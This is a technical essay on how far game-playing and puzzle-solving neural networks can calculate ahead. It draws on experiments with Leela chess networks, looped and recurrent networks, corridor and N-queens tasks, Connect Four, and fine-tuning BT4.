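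Errors accumulate quickly in a drawn line. With full sampling, the first move is right in 56.4% of the test puzzles, so at most that share of the clips can be right throughout. After a wrong move, the clip continues from a different position, and the recorded solution no longer applies. A fair measure of reach would therefore score each ply only in clips that are correct up to that point. The opponent's replies need separate treatment, because an unrecorded reply may be just as good as the recorded one.

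With the same training budget, a model that learns to draw several moves together also chooses the first move more accurately than one that learns to draw only the first, even though the researchers play only that move. The model may be using the continuation to choose the move. It may also learn more from each puzzle, because a clip contains more moves and boards than a single picture.

The model generates all the frames of a clip together, so a later move can influence the first. But the model can also choose a natural first move and then draw a sensible continuation, and a correct clip doesn't show which happened. Changing the board gives better evidence of what the first move depends on. In one puzzle, the right move is a rook sacrifice that forces mate in three. Razlighi and colleagues removed one piece at a time and measured the model's confidence in the sacrifice. That confidence depended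 on the queen that gives the final checks and on the bishop and pawn that cover the king's escape squares. When they added a bishop that made an immediate mate possible, the model switched to that mate.

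## Whether more computation or different training extends the reach

A network that misses long lines may have too few layers to work them out, or it may have learned too little in training. Researchers cannot separate these causes by measuring the accuracy of a single trained network, because its layers and training are both fixed. They have therefore changed one or the other and measured how well the networks solve problems that are hard or require looking far ahead.

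### Reading a move after each layer

Sandmann and colleagues tested how Leela's T82 network plays with less computation. They used the method that revealed the forgotten puzzles to read a move after each of the network's 15 layers, then had the resulting players compete in a tournament. The table numbers the layers from 0 to 14.

| Last layer used | None | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
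| Rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, changes little until layer 11, and then climbs by more than 1,100 points in the last three layers. Solve rates on the 10,000 puzzles of Ruoss and colleagues follow a similar pattern. The late acceleration is greatest on the hardest puzzles, where the solve rate rises up to 24.8 times as fast per layer as it does in the middle layers. This ratio is probably large because the middle layers add very little. If each middle layer added 0.2 percentage points, each late layer would add about five.

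This pattern fits the argument that hard puzzles need more serial steps, but the puzzles are grouped by rating rather than length, and the number of layers the network needs to find a solution is only loosely related to the solution's length. In one mate in two, the network's top choice is a greedy capture in the early layers, a check by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The winning knight sacrifice becomes the top choice only in the final output. In many forgotten puzzles, however, a mate of the same length is already the top choice at an earlier layer.

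The late layers may also gain so much because they bring together information that the network computed earlier. Until about layer 11, the network stores much of what it has worked out about the player's next move on that move's destination square. It then transfers this information to the destination square of the present move, where the policy head can use it.

Stopping early also underestimates what a shallower network could do. Training rewards only the final output, so the middle layers don't need to hold a usable ranking of moves, and their ranking barely correlates with the final one. A network trained with only 11 layers would presumably play far better than T82 does when it stops at layer 10.

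### Running the same layers more often

A recurrent network applies one block of layers repeatedly, so a researcher can add iterations after training without adding weights. If the block has learned a general step of calculation, more iterations should let the network solve harder problems than those it trained on.

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested whether more computation helps networks solve harder chess puzzles. They trained recurrent convolutional networks on 600,000 Lichess puzzles rated below 1385 and tested them on 100,000 puzzles with higher ratings, scoring only the first move. Each iteration runs four layers, and they trained the networks with 20 to 24 iterations. In the tests, they ran more iterations and used the output in which the network was most confident.

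The recurrent networks solved more of the harder puzzles than ordinary networks of comparable depth, and extra iterations raised their accuracy further. But the gain was modest compared with the same experiment on two other tasks:

- In the first task, the network reads a string of bits and reports, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Networks that had trained on 32-bit strings solved about 25–35% of 40-bit strings without many extra iterations, and over 90% with them.
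- In the second, the network marks the shortest path through a maze. Networks that had trained on 9×9 mazes solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and more than 70% after five extra iterations.

Longer strings and larger mazes need more of the same steps, but a higher-rated chess puzzle may need a motif that never appears in easy puzzles. A network cannot learn that motif by running more iterations. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that the ratings may be a weak measure of how much computation a puzzle requires.

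The networks' intermediate outputs also differ between bit strings and chess. On bit strings, the network settles the bits in order, starting with the first, much as a simple program would. In the published chess example, the output hardly changes for 14 iterations, with equal confidence in every square. By the 15th, the network favours several moves of one rook and a queen check, and over later iterations it settles on the right rook move. Nothing in this output suggests that each iteration adds a move to the line.

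### Later looped networks

Extra iterations can also make an answer worse, which researchers call overthinking. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) describes recurrent networks that trained on 9×9 mazes and solved mazes as large as 201×201 with high success rates. They also trained on the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles and were tested on harder ones. Such networks avoid overthinking only if they receive the original input again at every iteration, which is called recall.

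Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, explains why recall matters. A network can run for any number of iterations without harm if it settles at a fixed point, a state that the next iteration leaves unchanged. With recall, the fixed point x* satisfies

x* = f(x*, x₀),

where f is one iteration and x₀ is the position on the board. The final state can then vary smoothly with the position. Without recall, x₀ drops out of the equation, and the network can only end in one of a fixed set of isolated states, whatever the position.

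Labovich trained small, single-layer looped transformers on chess, Sudoku and the bit-string task, and ran them for up to 500 iterations. Networks with recall did better on the harder problems in every task. Normalising the state after each iteration, which helps the network settle, improved the best result by 13 points on Sudoku and 4.5 points on chess. However, some networks with a stable loop still did poorly on harder problems.

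Recent results on Sudoku show that extra iterations can soon add little accuracy. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a looped network called InfiLoop solved 86.5% of very hard puzzles after 936 layer evaluations, 92.4% after 3,744 and 92.7% after 24,960. An older looped network, TRM, solved only 83.7% with 24,960 evaluations, fewer than InfiLoop solved with 936, so what the repeated layers had learned mattered more than how many times they ran.

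The network in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) was trained with 16 iterations per call, and its solver can call it several times on one puzzle. Its accuracy was 90.3% with four iterations per call and 99.9% with 16, but 0.05 points lower with 32 than with 16. Solutions also took the fewest total iterations with 16 per call, averaging about 62 (3.9 calls), compared with 152 (38 calls) with four and 96 (3.0 calls) with 32.

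Both chess tests of recurrent convolutional networks sorted the puzzles by rating rather than line length, so it is unknown whether extra iterations help more in a mate in four than in a mate in two.

### A corridor with one wall

To study the effect of training, Razlighi and colleagues built a task in which only the distance to a wall varies. An agent stands at a fork between two mirror-image corridors. The wall blocks one of them, between one and twelve cells from the fork, and the model has to choose the open one. Each map has a twin with the wall in the other corridor, so a model that ignores the wall is right 50% of the time.

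The researchers trained copies of their video model on the same 40,000 maps. One copy learned to draw only the first move, and it was right 99.4% of the time with the wall one cell away, 92.8% at two cells and 57.8% at three. It was at chance from five cells on. Another copy learned to draw the first eight moves of the route, and its first move was right 99–100% of the time for walls up to eight cells away. The table shows how these results changed with more training and includes a copy that learned the same eight moves as separate examples.

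| What the model learned to draw | Amount of training | Wall 3–8 cells away (%) | Wall 12 cells away (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move only | Standard | 54.2 | about 50 |
| First move only | Twice | 84.7 | 70.9 |
| First move only | Eight times | 100 | 100 |
| Eight moves of the route together | Standard | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| The same eight moves as separate examples | Standard | 53.4 | not given |
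| The same eight moves as separate examples | Eight times | 94.2 | 70.0 |

The first copy's apparent fixed horizon of two or three cells after standard training was due to too little training, not to a limit of the architecture. With eight times as much training on the same maps and targets, the same architecture chose correctly at every distance.

Drawing the route helps because it breaks one distant connection into several short ones. A model that learns only the first move has to learn that the move depends on a wall twelve cells away. When the model also draws the later moves, each depends on something nearby, and the model can learn to follow the corridor. Drawing a continuation of similar length that wandered off the route gave no benefit for walls five or more cells away, so the extra drawing alone does not explain the gain. The benefit extends somewhat beyond the drawn moves. With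 only eight moves drawn, accuracy was 96% for a wall ten cells away, 87% at 14 cells and 71% at 16.

The video model's first move does not seem to depend on the continuation it draws. Razlighi and colleagues tested this in chess by forcing the model to show either the strongest reply to its move or a weak one. The choice of reply changed the first move in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles. Learning to draw later moves therefore seems to improve what the network computes before it draws them.

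A network can reach further on familiar problems without learning a general method. The researchers also trained classifiers, which choose the move directly instead of drawing it. After twelve passes over the training maps, they solved every fork in the training layout. When the two corridors met at a right angle, a layout absent from training, the classifier that had learned only the first move was right 58.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the video model that drew the route. The classifiers had apparently learned a shortcut for one layout, much as KataGo learned to judge the kinds of cyclic groups in its training but not new kinds.

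### Dead ends and forced wins

Following a corridor involves no branching, whereas a chess player has to consider different replies. The N-queens puzzle, in which N queens must be placed on an N×N board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal, is closer to chess in this respect. Razlighi and colleagues selected boards on which the next row has exactly two candidate squares. One allows a complete solution, and the other leads to a dead end, either at once or after one or two more queens. To reject the wrong square, the model has to detect that every continuation from it fails.

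| Correct first placement (%) | Dead end at once | After one more queen | After two more queens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, learned the next queen only | 71.7 | 62.3 | 48.5 |
| Image model, learned all remaining queens | 90.4 | 80.2 | 58.7 |

Learning the whole solution improved accuracy at every distance, but accuracy still declined with distance. The model that learned one queen at a time was at chance, again 50%, when the dead end was two queens away. The researchers did not report a longer training run on this test, so it is unclear whether more training would have removed that limit, as it did in the corridors.

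The same model did no better with 20 denoising steps instead of one, scoring 58.5%, 53.6% and 46.6%. This is a poor test of whether more serial steps extend the reach, because the added steps mostly turn a blend of candidate moves into a single random choice.

Connect Four adds an opponent. The game is solved, so the exact number of moves to a forced win is known. Razlighi and colleagues tested the image model on positions with no immediate win or threat, and counted a move as correct if it kept the win.

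| Moves the winner needs | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model keeps the win (%) | 81.5 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 72.5 |

Accuracy falls by only nine points between the nearest wins and the most distant ones. In each group, the model scores 14 to 21 points higher than a rule that looks one move ahead. As in the chess endgames, a distant win does not always require a long calculation, since several columns may preserve the win and a player can learn which formations tend to win. The groups also differ in more than distance. Learning the continuation did not help in this game. On the hard positions, the video model scored 64.5% with it and 65.4% without it.

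### What carries over to chess and Go

The corridor task most resembles a ladder in Go, where a distant stone at the end of a single path decides the first move. In the Leela Zero tests, networks with more than enough layers to connect the two ends of a ladder still ignored the ladder breaker. The corridor result supports the possibility that these networks had not yet learned the connection.

The analogy with chess tactics is weaker. Razlighi and colleagues trained the video model on one million chess puzzles, once with the first move only and once with the continuation. The continuation raised first-move accuracy from 33.7% to 41.7%. The gain shrank as solutions got longer, from 14.7 points on solutions with one move to 8.3 with two, 6.5 with three and 6.3 with four or more. If the continuation mainly extended the model's reach, accuracy should have risen most on the longest solutions.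 A one-move puzzle has no later moves to foresee, so much of the benefit must come from learning more about chess in general.

The corridor model started with no experience of the task and saw only 40,000 maps, whereas Leela's networks trained on enormous numbers of self-play positions. Too little training therefore probably doesn't explain why a strong network misses common patterns, but it remains a plausible explanation for misses on long lines whose motifs rarely occur in games.

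Sudoku is an even weaker guide to chess, because it has no opponent and a network can check a proposed solution against the whole grid. The looped networks can solve harder problems of some kinds by repeating computation, but their gains are little help in estimating how many plies an extra iteration would add to the lines a chess network can solve.

In the corridor task, longer training alone removed a sharp fall in accuracy to the level of guessing. A similar fall in a chess or Go network would therefore not be enough to show that the network has a fixed horizon. To attribute the fall to the architecture, a researcher would have to show that it persists as training continues.

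### Fine-tuning a strong chess network

Miłosz and colleagues changed the training of BT4 while keeping its architecture. Starting from the released network, they trained it for another 2,000 steps in several ways. Most versions played against themselves without search and became more likely to repeat moves that improved the value head's estimate. The researchers' preferred version also had a penalty for drifting away from the original policy:

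Σ π₀(a) log(π₀(a) / π(a)),

where π₀(a) is the original network's probability for move a and π(a) is the new one. The penalty becomes very large if the new network abandons a move that the original considered promising. Another version learned directly from the solutions to Lichess puzzles, without any of the puzzles in the test sets.

| BT4 policy head | Random puzzles (%) | Puzzles rated 2400 or more (%) | Mates in four (%) | Change in rating |
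|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.85 | 60.01 | 77.16 | – |
| Self-play with the penalty | 94.87 | 62.67 | 81.38 | +12 (±8) |
| Puzzle solutions | 96.80 | 67.95 | not given | −258 (±9) |

Self-play improved accuracy mainly on mates of three moves or more, since the network already solved nearly all the shorter ones. As a result, accuracy declined less steeply with mate length, even though the network had no additional layers.

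The network seems to have achieved this mostly by reordering moves that already had high probabilities. Of the 6,840 positions in the random puzzles where the original chose a wrong move, the self-play version corrected 1,595. It corrected about 41% of those where the original had given the right move a probability above 0.3, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 0.05, and none where the right move had ranked sixth or lower. In the positions where the right move had a high probability, the original network may have computed the solution but ranked another move higher, or computed only part of it. Self-play is slow to discover neglected moves because the network learns only from the moves it tries, so 2,000 steps may not show what longer training could achieve.

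A version without the penalty solved 79.2% of mates in four, about two percentage points more than the original, but its typical probability of producing the whole solution when sampling its moves fell from 0.344 to 0.107. It put so much probability on its first choices that, in the positions it still got wrong, the right move had almost none.

Training on puzzle solutions gave by far the largest gain on hard puzzles, nearly eight points. But in 1,000 games against the original network, this version won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the loss of strength to the difference between puzzles and the positions that arise in the network's own games. Training only on puzzles does little to teach a network when an attack fails.

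Part of the gain on puzzles may therefore come from attacking and sacrificing more often, with no change in how far ahead the network looks. Steering T82 away from safe moves also raised its puzzle accuracy, without any further training. It would help separate the two effects to test the network on pairs of nearly identical positions, where a sacrifice wins in the first but fails in the second because of a small change to the defence. A network that had only become more likely to sacrifice would improve on the first position of each pair and get worse on the second.
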